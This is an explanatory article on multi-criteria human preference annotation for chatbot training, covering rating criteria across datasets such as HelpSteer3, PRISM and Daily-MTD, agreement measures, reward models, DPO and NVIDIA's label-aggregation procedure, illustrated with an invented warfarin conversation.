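# Multi-criteria human preference data for multi-turn dialogue: expert annotation and the trade-offs between quality criteria

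## What is multi-criteria preference data, and how does it train a chatbot?

Multi-criteria preference data are records of people judging a chatbot's replies. A typical record holds a conversation, two candidate replies to its latest message, a verdict on which reply is better, and separate ratings for qualities such as clarity and safety. AI companies and research groups train chatbots on these records. A language model first learns to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, which is a different task from answering a person well. Training on human judgements of replies is one of the main ways to teach it to answer well.

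Papers in this field use different names for the same things. A *criterion* is one separately rated quality of a reply, also called an axis, attribute or dimension. The *overall label* is a single judgement of which reply is better, all things considered. A *preference pair* is two replies to the same conversation and a judgement of which is better. *Annotators* are the people who judge the replies, and the *annotator pool* is the group a project hires them from, such as crowdworkers, graduates in a subject or licensed clinicians. An *LLM judge* is a language model that rates replies in place of a person.

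### One record

Take an invented conversation. In turn 1 a user mentions that they take warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. The talk moves on to other things. In turn 5 the user asks whether ibuprofen is fine for a sore back. The chatbot drafts two replies. Reply A is short and clear, and forgets the warfarin. Reply B remembers it and warns of bleeding, but it is long and hedged. An annotator reads the whole conversation and scores both replies from 1 (worst) to 5 (best):

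| Criterion | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 5 | 3 |
| Safety | 2 | 5 |
| Contextual awareness | 1 | 5 |

*Contextual awareness* is how well a reply uses, and stays consistent with, what came earlier in the conversation. If the annotator then picks B as the better reply overall, that choice is the overall label.

The conversation is made up, but taking ibuprofen with warfarin is a real danger. Britain's health service, the NHS, advises people on warfarin to avoid ibuprofen unless a doctor has agreed to it, and to use paracetamol for everyday pain (*Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements*). A Danish cohort study of 51,794 patients who started anticoagulants after a blood clot, *Bleeding risk using non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs with anticoagulants after venous thromboembolism* (2025), found a bleeding rate 1.79 times as high while patients were using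 ibuprofen.

Reply A is a bad answer only because of the first message. Someone who read only turn 5 would see little wrong with it, since ibuprofen is an ordinary answer to a sore back. An annotator who skims the history could easily give A a 4 for safety, so the accuracy of this rating depends on how well the annotator remembers the conversation. The rating is a *turn-level judgement*, which assesses one reply in its context, whereas a *conversation-level judgement* would assess the whole exchange, including turns 2 to 4.

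The format varies between datasets. MultiPref, which *ResponseRank* (2025) uses in its experiments, has 10,461 pairs of replies with four annotations each, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. Annotators give separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and record how strong their preferences are. After the longest texts are removed, about 26% of the annotations are ties. The experiments in *ResponseRank* leave these ties out of training.

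### Measuring agreement

If two annotators disagree about Reply A, is one of them careless, or is the question hard? Before anyone can ask that, they need a measure of how much annotators agree at all. The raw percentage flatters everybody, because people who label at random also agree some of the time. *Kappa* corrects for this. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, work through a small hypothetical case. Two obstetricians sort 20 fetal heart recordings into normal and abnormal. They agree on 17 of them, or 85%. One calls 30% of the recordings abnormal and the other 45%, so if both handed out verdicts at random at those rates, they would still agree on 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 52%. Kappa is the share of the remaining room that they actually fill:

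$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.69$$

$p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when annotators are looking for something rare, as unsafe replies often are. If two annotators each flag 5 of 100 replies as unsafe but never flag the same one, they still agree on the other 90. Chance alone would produce agreement on about 90.5, so kappa is about −0.05, slightly worse than chance.

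For InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for this kind of training, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through a screening test, and they agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). If each comparison is a two-way choice and chance agreement is 50%, that is a kappa of roughly 0.45. Higher figures may partly reflect what data was removed before agreement was measured. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) reports 0.89 on a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, but only after outlying annotations and the samples with the widest disagreement were removed.

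### From labels to a reward model

The warfarin record is one of tens of thousands. The standard training pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three stages.

In the first stage, people write good replies and the model learns to imitate them. OpenAI's dataset for this stage had about 13,000 prompts. Writing ideal replies is slow and expensive, and for qualities like tone or safety there is no single correct reply to copy. Liu, Shi and Sun point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that comparing two drafts is often much easier than writing a perfect one, so the second stage uses comparisons. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine replies at a time, over about 33,000 prompts. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, since four ranked replies yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36.

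Those pairs train a *reward model*, a model that gives a reply a score. Usually it is a language model whose last layer developers have swapped for one that puts out a single number. It takes in the conversation so far, $x$, and a reply, $y$, and returns a score $r(x, y)$. But no annotator ever supplied such a number. They supplied choices, and something has to connect the two. The standard connection is the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one reply is preferred:

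$$P(B \text{ preferred to } A) = \sigma\big(r(x,B) - r(x,A)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Say the half-trained reward model gives Reply B a score of 1.5 and Reply A a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, and the formula gives B a 73% chance of winning. Training then compares that prediction with what the annotator chose. With $y_w$ for the winning reply and $y_l$ for the losing one, the loss on a pair is

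$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

The annotator chose B, so the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the annotator had chosen A, the loss would have been about 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss over all pairs. This raises the scores of chosen responses and lowers the scores of rejected ones, with larger changes for pairs the model had ranked in the wrong order.

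Only the difference between two scores matters in the formula, so scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would also give 73%. OpenAI shifted its scores so that the contractors' own written replies averaged zero. The formula also assumes that all annotators share one scale of quality, as Liu and colleagues note. If one annotator values brevity and another values caution, the model treats their disagreement as noise around a common score.

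The reward model is trained only on the result that B beat A, without the ratings from the table. That result doesn't show that B won because of its warning and despite its length. Both features are equally available to the model, so it could learn to reward length as well as the warning.

Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into groups to test how well reward models predict people's choices. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors whose data they were trained on, and 69.6% of those made by a group they had never seen. This is close to how often the contractors agreed with each other.

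### From the reward model to the chatbot

In the third stage, the chatbot writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. The algorithm has usually been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each update small. This stage needs no new human labels, because a reward model trained on a few tens of thousands of comparisons can score replies to any number of prompts.

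It also means that the chatbot is now practising against an imperfect copy of human judgement. Left alone, it would drift towards whatever the reward model overrates. The standard remedy is a penalty for straying too far from the model that came out of stage one, so that the quantity to maximise becomes

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the chatbot in training gives to the reply, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the stage-one model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In InstructGPT's training each reply was a self-contained event. A prompt went in, a reply came out, the reward model scored it and the episode ended. If a bad answer in turn 5 caused trouble in turn 7, this set-up had no way to register it.

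The method worked well enough to become standard. Labellers preferred the replies of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a popular method, known as DPO, that trains the chatbot directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. For any reward, there is one ideal chatbot under the penalised objective above. The equation for that chatbot can be rearranged to give the reward as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the conversation. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference in reward between two replies to the same conversation, so the extra term cancels. DPO raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, and does so more strongly when the chatbot's implied scores rank the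 two in the wrong order. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has made Reply B twice as likely as it was at the start and Reply A half as likely. The implied score difference is 0.1 × log 4, about 0.14, which corresponds to a 53% chance that B wins. DPO is simpler and needs less computation, but it still assumes that one number per reply captures what people prefer.

### From one label to several criteria

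OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, the usual example of training on one overall label, only on labellers' rankings of replies. For its evaluations, it also had labellers give each reply a quality score from 1 to 7 and answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply made up facts or gave harmful advice. These criteria can conflict, for instance when a user asks for something dangerous. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Later datasets included separate criteria in the training data. Anthropic's 2022 data kept helpfulness and harmlessness apart, annotators for NVIDIA's HelpSteer series scored several attributes of each reply, and MultiPref contains a preference for each criterion as well as an overall one.

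People are still paid to judge responses because a simple program can't check every kind of answer. Programs can check answers in mathematics and much of programming, and rewards from such checks have driven much of the recent progress in reasoning. There is no such check for how well a response explains drug risks to a worried person or, in an example from Wang and colleagues, for the pace and plot of a story.

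Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent evidence on what automatic checks leave out. In *Where and What to Reward?*, they trained copies of one small model with the same algorithm and number of prompts, changing only the prompts and the source of the reward. A copy trained on mathematics with an answer checker averaged 47 on two conversation benchmarks, while a copy trained on open-ended chat with a reward model averaged 70. The chat-trained copy also matched the other on mathematics and science (46 against 45) and scored slightly lower on code (69 against 72). The prompts explain part of the gap, but on one fixed set of mostly scientific questions, replacing the checker with the reward model still raised the two conversation scores by 12.7 and 7.8 points.

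I would not lean on this too hard as a case for human annotators in particular.

The experiment compares a learned reward with an answer checker, and does not test whether the preferences behind the learned reward have to come from people. An LLM judge also scored both conversation benchmarks, and it may share some of the reward model's biases. The evidence on whether people are needed is more indirect. In 2025 Wang and colleagues knew of no evidence on how well language models role-playing specialists could replace real ones, and pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to annotate data despite owning the strongest models. This hiring had not stopped by mid-2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 lists "preference selection" first among the jobs that hired workers do to improve its models.

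## Which criteria are rated, and how are they defined?

The warfarin record had three criteria. Real datasets usually have more, and their lists rarely match. *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021), a survey of research papers, counted more than 27 criteria, and only a few papers used exactly the same ones. About half of the ratings labelled "coherence" actually measured relevance, consistency, or how well the chatbot kept track of context. Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, describe the same problem across language technology, where two experiments can both report a fluency score but measure different things. Readers therefore need the annotators' instructions to know what a clarity score of 4 means.

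### Four lists

For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues had annotators rate each reply from 1 to 5 on five criteria before choosing between the two replies. Each point on the scale has a written description, and two of the criteria also have tick-boxes for particular faults.

| HelpSteer3 criterion | A score of 1 | A score of 5 | Tick-boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness/Completeness | Everything is wrong, or the reply doesn't attempt the task | Fully accurate, with nothing necessary missing | Incorrect information; key information missing; missed requirement; unwarranted refusal; outdated |
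| Coherence/Clarity | Incomprehensible or irrelevant | Clear and consistent throughout | Irrelevant information; repetition; contradiction; awkward phrasing or formatting; change of style; unaddressed false premise, mistake or ambiguity; wrong language |
| Simple/Complex language | A child under six could follow it | Only an expert could follow it | None |
| Succinct/Verbose language | As short as it can be | Lengthy, wordy or full of extra detail | None |
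| Helpfulness/Overall | Misses the point completely | Does just what the user was after | None, but the annotator explains the score in 50–250 words |

By contrast, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) gave participants no guidance on what a good reply is. In late 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries filled in a survey, and 1,396 of them went on to chat with 21 models. After each conversation, they used sliders to rate seven statements, such as "was well-written and coherent", once for how well their favourite reply had done and once for how much each quality had mattered in choosing it. Both ratings concerned only the reply to their first message. Each slider position was recorded as a number from 1 to 100 that participants couldn't see, and they could choose N/A if a statement didn't apply.

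Daily-MTD contains 600 everyday dialogues of 2 to 10 turns. For *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple Judges*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had five language-technology researchers judge every dialogue on ten criteria and overall. The published definitions come from the instructions for five LLM judges, which labelled a separate training set on the same criteria. The human annotators presumably used similar definitions.

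*Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (Beikzadeh and colleagues, 2026) takes five criteria from clinical research on what patients value and adds safety as a sixth. Empathy covers emotional understanding and validation. Support for self-motivated change means helping people resolve their own ambivalence, and patient autonomy means respecting their right to decide. The other two clinical criteria are active listening and trust. Six licensed clinicians compared pairs of replies on each criterion. The clinical support for these criteria is modest, since studies of the bond between therapist and patient put its correlation with treatment outcomes at 0.22 to 0.26, which corresponds to only 5–7% of the variation in outcomes between patients.

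Sorted roughly by subject, the four lists look like this:

| Subject | HelpSteer3 | PRISM | Daily-MTD | Psychotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and content | Correctness/Completeness | Factuality | Accuracy, Informativeness | – |
| Clear writing and reasoning | Coherence/Clarity | Fluency | Logicality, Conversationality | – |
| Relevance | Coherence/Clarity | Helpfulness | Relevance | – |
| Harm | – | Safety | Safety | Safety |
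| Length and difficulty | Succinct/Verbose, Simple/Complex | – | – | – |
| Style and warmth | – | Creativity | Creativity, Personalization, Interactivity, Emotionality | Empathy, active listening, trust |
| Values and choices | – | Values, diversity of viewpoints | – | Autonomy, self-motivated change |
| Scale | 1–5 | Slider, 1–100 or N/A | 1–10, or A/B/Fair for a pair | Better reply, or a tie |

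Different rating schemes can count the same fault under different criteria. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a user asks for a poem about summer. One assistant writes rhyming verse and the other writes a paragraph that reads like prose. A HelpSteer3 annotator could tick "misses a requirement" for the prose and lower its Correctness score. Tang and colleagues' five LLM judges all rated the assistants equal on Accuracy and favored the one that wrote verse on Creativity.

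### Clarity

In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) asked 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical users, what they look for when they try out a model. Correctness came first, at 92%, and clarity second, at 59%. Itzhak and colleagues also point out that two people can judge by the same criterion but interpret it differently.

HelpSteer3 defines Coherence/Clarity very broadly. A reply can lose points for being hard to follow, repeating itself, contradicting an earlier turn, or being in the wrong language. If the user writes in Chinese and the chatbot answers in English, the suggested deduction is 2 points. For an answer in Japanese it is 4, even if the answer is well written, because the guidelines assume the user can read English. A clarity score of 1 is therefore hard to interpret on its own, and the tick-boxes are the only part of the rating that shows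 later users of the data what went wrong.

Annotators also take points off here for excess length, but only when the extra words are irrelevant or repetitive. If a reply is so short that it leaves out something important, they take the points off Correctness instead. A highly technical reply can score 5 for both complexity and clarity if the user is a specialist, but it should lose clarity points if an average adult asked the question and a much simpler answer was possible.

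PRISM's fluency slider is narrower, and participants interpret it themselves. Its data are also of little use for studying long-windedness, because Kirk and colleagues instructed the models to stay within 50 words. In Daily-MTD, clarity falls partly under Logicality (well-structured reasoning without contradictions) and partly under Conversationality (fluent, natural language). A reply could score well on one and badly on the other, whereas in HelpSteer3 it would get a single middling score. The psychotherapy list has no clarity criterion. Beikzadeh and colleagues argue that in therapy the right kind of clarity depends on how the patient communicates and what they are ready to hear, so a fixed standard would fit poorly.

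### Safety

PRISM has one of the narrowest definitions of safety: the reply "was safe and doesn't risk harm to myself and others". DICES, a collection of 990 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into bad behaviour, has one of the broadest. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models simulate human answers, reproduces the question that DICES annotators answered. They had to consider violence, unsafe advice, explicit material, stereotypes, slurs, false claims and conspiracy theories, and then answer yes, no or unsure to whether the chatbot's last reply was unsafe for *any* reason.

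By that standard, a false claim about the moon landing is a safety problem, whereas in HelpSteer3 it would be a correctness problem. The psychotherapy definition also includes, for example, recognising a crisis and staying within the limits of one's competence, which neither of the other definitions mentions explicitly. A chatbot's confident diagnosis could fail on competence even if it were right.

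HelpSteer3 has no safety criterion. Wang and colleagues used software and manual checks to remove conversations with harmful, illegal or biased content before annotation, and annotators then flagged any that had been missed. One flag covers requests for unsafe content, and another covers requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. If an annotator selects either, nobody rates the task, whatever the user's motives. For example, the guidelines require annotators to skip a request from a novelist whose hero has to build a makeshift bomb to escape from prison.

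The filter spares annotators unpleasant material, and Wang and colleagues wanted to reduce the direct risk that models trained on the data would do harmful things. But it would also have removed the warfarin conversation before anyone rated it. A reward model trained only on HelpSteer3 gets almost no direct evidence about which of two medical answers is better, or about when to refuse a dangerous request. Developers need another source for that evidence, such as separate labels for harm.

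Ratings on a safety criterion may not be informative. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States for a project called HUMAINE. Each participant picked a topic and sent the same messages to two chatbots, side by side, for at least three turns. They then chose a winner, or a tie, on four criteria and overall. On the criterion "Trust, Ethics & Safety", 65% of the comparisons were ties, compared with 10% for the overall choice.

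Petrova and colleagues suggest that current models may be about equally safe, or that ordinary chats may seldom test their safety. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe, for example, learns very little about how a chatbot would respond to a suicidal teenager. The breadth of the criterion may also matter, since it includes reliability and transparency, which are hard to judge in a chat of median length (six turns).

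The PRISM slider ratings are consistent with both explanations. On average, participants rated their favourite replies 85 out of 100 for safety, but rated safety only 72 as a reason for choosing them. For helpfulness, the two averages were almost equal, at about 82 and 83. If nearly all the candidate replies are safe, safety gives people little reason to pick one over another. The lower rating for safety as a reason doesn't show that they would accept an unsafe reply.

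Collecting additional ordinary conversations would be an inefficient way to improve safety ratings. DICES used adversarial conversations, and Petrova and colleagues recommend scenarios built around sensitive topics and high-stakes advice. That is close to the material HelpSteer3 filters out. Such topics also come up often. Health was the most common subject in HUMAINE, at 12.9% of conversations, although not all of those users will have wanted advice.

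### Contextual awareness

None of the four lists has a separate criterion for how well a reply uses the earlier conversation, but they usually cover it under other criteria. HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, does have a separate criterion for it.

HelpSteer3 annotators read the whole conversation but judge only the final reply. Under Coherence/Clarity, they look for contradictions, repetitions and unwarranted changes of style compared with earlier turns. Forgetting an earlier detail is a different fault from contradicting it. If Reply A had included the sentence "Since you aren't on any other medication, ibuprofen is fine," it would have contradicted turn 1, and the annotator would have lowered the clarity score. Reply A actually just leaves out the warfarin, which fits most naturally under "key information is missing", a Correctness tick-box. Another annotator might reasonably call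 it a contradiction, since the advice makes no sense for someone on warfarin. A researcher who wanted to measure memory with HelpSteer3 ratings would therefore have to look at both Correctness and Coherence/Clarity, and both ratings also reflect many other faults.

Under the guidelines, annotators also treat each conversation as self-contained, so a chatbot can't lose points for forgetting an earlier one. They may assume that the conversation will continue, so a clarifying question such as "Are you still taking warfarin?" can be the best reply even though it doesn't answer the user's question.

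Daily-MTD divides memory of the conversation among at least four criteria. Accuracy includes consistency throughout the dialogue, Logicality includes keeping "causal chains" intact across turns, Relevance includes carrying the context forward, and Safety includes watching for risks over the whole conversation. These criteria cover more ways of losing track of a conversation than HelpSteer3's do, but they still don't give a single score for memory.

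The other two lists barely cover it. PRISM's sliders apply to the reply to the participant's opening message, when there is no earlier exchange to remember. The psychotherapy list includes active listening, but the patient questions in that study were single Reddit posts, so a clinician could judge only whether the reply showed attention to that post.

### Scales with no good end

A more correct reply is better, but a more verbose one may be better or worse, depending on what the user wanted. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form for documenting this kind of experiment, uses the category "Features" for criteria where having more of a property doesn't generally make an output better. HelpSteer3's scales for complexity and verbosity both belong in this category. The guidelines explicitly allow a reply to get a 5 for verbosity either by rambling or by being rich in useful detail.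 The rating also depends on the question, so two replies of the same length can get different scores if one user asked for an essay and the other asked for a yes or no.

Some of PRISM's statements are borderline cases. One is that the reply "summarised multiple viewpoints or different worldviews", which suits a question about abortion but would be strange for one about back pain, so the N/A option helps. People also disagree about how much such qualities matter in general. Before the conversations began, Kirk and colleagues had participants rate the importance of each quality from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89. Reflecting the user's own values averaged 54, with ratings spread widely on both sides.

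This becomes a practical problem as soon as someone adds the scores up. Suppose an annotator overlooks the flag for medical advice and rates the two warfarin replies under HelpSteer3. The scores are invented, but they follow the written descriptions:

| Criterion | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness/Completeness | 2 | 5 |
| Coherence/Clarity | 5 | 3 |
| Simple/Complex language | 2 | 3 |
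| Succinct/Verbose language | 1 | 4 |
| Sum | 10 | 15 |

Reply B wins by 5 points, but 4 of those come from its longer text and harder words. A reward based on this sum would train the chatbot to write long, complicated replies. If a developer prefers short, simple replies and reverses those two scales, so that a 1 becomes a 5 and a 2 becomes a 4, Reply A wins by 16 to 13. The reward would then favor a reply that overlooks the warfarin because it is shorter and simpler. Without the two descriptive scales, B wins by one point, 8 to 7.

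### The same replies under Daily-MTD

In Daily-MTD, an annotator compares two conversations that are identical until, say, turn 5, where one continues with Reply A and the other with Reply B. The annotator marks each criterion A, B or Fair. Daily-MTD has no scale for length or difficulty.

Reply B should win Accuracy because A's answer is wrong for this user, Logicality because A breaks the link between the warfarin and the risk of bleeding, and Relevance because A doesn't carry the context forward. B also wins Safety and Informativeness. Reply A probably wins Conversationality, since it sounds more natural, and Interactivity, which includes not overloading the user. Personalization, Creativity and Emotionality are ties, rated Fair.

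Reply A lost five criteria because of its only mistake, which makes the result look much more decisive than 8 to 7. Under HelpSteer3, the same mistake lowered one score in the table. A developer who counted criteria would give forgetfulness a very heavy weight without deciding to. Beikzadeh and colleagues found a milder form of this overlap in real data. When they needed a shorter list, they dropped active listening because it largely duplicated the other criteria in the preference pairs.

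## How do annotators combine the ratings into one preference?

An annotator who has scored both warfarin replies on every criterion still has to choose the better one. NVIDIA's annotators make this choice separately from the scores, following written instructions about which criteria matter most. Adding up the scores would work poorly, as the HelpSteer3 sums showed. NVIDIA then merges several annotators' choices into one overall label. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) documents both steps in detail, and the HelpSteer3 team used a revised version of the procedure the following year.

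### One annotator's choice

For HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators first rated each reply on five criteria: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose a preference label from −3 to 3. A label of −3 means Reply 1 is much better, −2 means it is better, and −1 means it is slightly better. A label of 1 means Reply 2 is slightly better, 2 means it is better, and 3 means it is much better.

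Wang and colleagues left 0, a tie, off the scale to stop annotators from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder at small differences. Annotators would probably have used a tie option often, as they did in MultiPref. They can decline to choose only by selecting a seventh option, "neither response is valid", which is for two replies so bad that picking the better one would be pointless.

The annotator then explains the choice in writing. In 2024 these justifications averaged about 480 characters. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues asked for only 10 to 50 words and told annotators to avoid first-person phrases such as "I think that", which makes it harder to justify a choice by personal taste, such as a liking for short replies. Annotators may use a search engine to check facts, but not a chatbot.

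Three to five people label each pair independently.

### The order of priority

The guidelines also rank the criteria, and the ranking changed between the two datasets:

| Priority | HelpSteer2-Preference (2024) | HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Following instructions | Helpfulness/Overall |
| 2 | Correctness | Correctness/Completeness |
| 3 | Formatting | Coherence/Clarity, including formatting |
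| 4 | Clarity | Succinct/Verbose language, only to break a tie |
| 5 | – | Simple/Complex language, only to break a tie |

In the 2025 version, following instructions has become part of Correctness, where it comes before factual accuracy. Annotators weigh the impact of mistakes rather than count them. The guidelines use the example of a user who asks who won the 2024 European football championship. One reply correctly names Spain but gets the date and the city wrong. The other has the right date and city but names England. The first reply is preferred, even though it has more mistakes, because the user wanted to know the winner.

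Length and difficulty normally have no direct effect on the choice, because the clarity and correctness scores already cover rambling and omissions. If two replies tie on everything else, the annotator should slightly prefer the shorter one.

Helpfulness/Overall is an odd criterion to put first, because it summarizes the other four ratings and anything else the annotator thinks relevant, with no formula for combining them. The written order therefore constrains annotators less than it appears to. An annotator who cares more about clarity than the guidelines allow can give the clearer reply a higher helpfulness score, and the preference will follow that score.

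A second rule links the helpfulness scores to the strength of the preference:

| Preference | Gap in helpfulness scores |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | 0–1 |
| Better | 1–2 |
| Much better | 2 or more |

The ranges overlap, so annotators have some discretion. Suppose again that nobody flags the warfarin conversation as medical advice, and that an annotator gives Reply A a 2 for helpfulness and Reply B a 4. The gap allows either "better" or "much better". But under another instruction, the label should be "much better" if one answer is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake. That applies here, so the label is 3 if A is Reply 1 and B is Reply 2.

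An annotator who has forgotten the warfarin judges both replies correct and one much clearer. The guidelines prescribe "better" for that case, so the label is −2. The two annotators are five points apart, although both followed the instructions and put correctness first.

The people who wrote the guidelines chose the order of the criteria, which determines how annotators make trade-offs. They decided that accuracy should usually outweigh clarity and that brevity should hardly count. NVIDIA changed its order within a year, and OpenAI used one order for InstructGPT's training data and another for the final evaluation. A company building a tutor for young children might reasonably put simple language near the top, and the same annotators would then label the same replies differently.

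Without such a policy, each annotator would rank the criteria in their own way, and the labels would mix dozens of rankings. But with it, anyone who uses the labels to study what people like in a reply is also measuring what NVIDIA told the annotators to prefer.

### Do annotators follow the order?

Annotators' preferences mostly seem to follow their helpfulness ratings. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the correlation between the preference and the gap in helpfulness scores is 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect correlation, and 93.4% of strong preferences came with a gap of 3 or 4 points. The published 2024 guidelines don't contain the rule about gaps, so annotators seem to have kept the two judgements consistent without it. The correlation uses merged scores, after NVIDIA had removed outliers, so one person's ratings and choices would probably match less closely.

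Despite the high correlation, the extra comparison adds information when the ratings are equal, because two replies can both deserve a 3 while one is slightly better. Among pairs with equal helpfulness scores, the merged label still favoured one reply in 45.5% of cases.

The written justifications from 2024 also fit the order of priority that NVIDIA wrote down the following year. Wang and colleagues had a language model check which criteria each justification discussed. Helpfulness came up in 77.5%, correctness in 61.4%, coherence in 30.3%, verbosity in 23.6% and complexity in 8.0%. Manner, such as friendliness or humour, came up in only 5.9%. These justifications are weak evidence of annotators' motives, though, because people who have just rated five criteria will naturally explain their choices in terms of those criteria.

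For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues counted keywords in the annotators' justifications. Words linked to correctness ("accurate", "missing") appeared in 49.4% of them, and words linked to coherence ("clear", "redundant") in 49.5%. In science and engineering conversations, the share for correctness was 62.4%. These counts are rough. The two papers applied the same list of correctness words to the 2024 justifications, but one reports 12.9% and the other 67.7%.

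The role of length is harder to reconcile with the guidelines, which told annotators to use it only as a tie-breaker and choose the shorter of two tied replies. Yet 31.2% of the HelpSteer3 justifications contain a word about length. Some of those words, such as "detailed" and "thorough", may be praise for completeness, which is allowed. Preferred replies were also longer than rejected ones in every part of the dataset, by 3.6% in the multilingual part and 19.4% in the programming part. The difference in programming may be partly because annotators were told to check that code had enough comments, which add length. A reward model trained on these labels still learns that longer replies are somewhat better, although the guidelines don't say so.

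### From several labels to one

For each pair, NVIDIA keeps the three labels closest to one another, averages them and rounds to the nearest whole number. If these three labels span more than two points, it drops the pair. It also excludes pairs that average 0 from reward-model training. In the table below, the first two examples come from *HelpSteer2-Preference* and the others are invented.

| Labels | Three closest | Span | Average | Result |
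|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | 4 | 1.33 | Dropped |
| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | 2 | −0.33 | 0, not used for training |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −3, −3, 2, 2, 3 | 2, 2, 3 | 1 | 2.33 | 2 |
| −2, −1, −1, 3, 3 | −2, −1, −1 | 1 | −1.33 | −1 |

In the first row, two annotators chose Reply 1 and two chose Reply 2. The four labels average 0.25, which is practically a tie. Removing the −3 as the outlier would have turned this into a slight preference for Reply 2. Only the limit on the span of the labels keeps the pair out of the data.

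That limit doesn't help in the fourth row. Two of the five annotators thought Reply 1 was *much* better, but the final label is just 2, which doesn't record their disagreement.

The last row could come from the warfarin pair if three annotators skimmed the history and preferred the short reply, while two remembered the drug and gave Reply B a 3. The procedure would then remove the two careful annotators' ratings as outliers and record a slight preference for the dangerous reply. Because the filter keeps the largest cluster of ratings, its result depends on how many annotators read carefully, and it would have worked well if three had remembered the drug and two had skimmed.

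Annotators cannot give a label of 0, so labels that favor different replies can fall within two points of each other only if they are −1 and 1. Any mix of three such labels averages 1/3 or −1/3, which rounds to 0. The training data therefore contain no pair on which the retained annotators chose different replies. Every 0 in the dataset comes from a split vote, not from three annotators who saw no difference.

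In HelpSteer2-Preference, the limit on the span removed 10% of the pairs, leaving 9,125. Of these, 22% were removed because their ratings averaged 0, which left 7,118 pairs for training and validation. HelpSteer3 uses the same procedure, except that a single vote for "neither response is valid" removes the whole pair, not just that annotator's label.

Averaging also assumes that the steps on the scale are equal, so that "slightly better" is as far from "better" as "better" is from "much better". Annotators may not use the words that way. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) used HelpSteer3's individual labels to test whether a stronger judgement predicts that an annotator whose label was withheld will agree. Their results support using the strength of a preference, but not treating the steps as equal.

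### What filtering does to kappa

The raw labels in HelpSteer2-Preference have a kappa of 0.489, which is moderate agreement. Keeping the three closest labels for each pair and dropping pairs whose labels are widely spread raises it to 0.843. Also removing pairs whose labels average 0 raises it to 0.878. All three kappas give large disagreements more weight.

Removing outliers improves agreement, as Wang and colleagues conclude, but it would do the same for random labels. Suppose five annotators each toss a coin to choose between two replies. At least three of them must get the same result, so the three closest labels always agree, and kappa after filtering is 1. The effect is weaker with six possible labels and often only three or four annotators, but filtering still raises agreement. The kappa of 0.489 before filtering is therefore the better guide to how often two people agree about a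 pair of replies, while the 0.878 after filtering shows how consistent the training data are.

For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues expanded the protocol to 40,476 pairs and more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, and hired separate annotator pools for specialist material:

| Part | Pairs | Requirement for annotators | Vendor | Kappa after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | No specific expertise | Scale AI | 0.896 |
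| Science and engineering | 4,918 | Degree in a relevant subject | Scale AI | 0.894 |
| Programming | 8,857 | Work experience in software engineering | Scale AI | 0.897 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | Fluency in the language | Translated | 0.857 |
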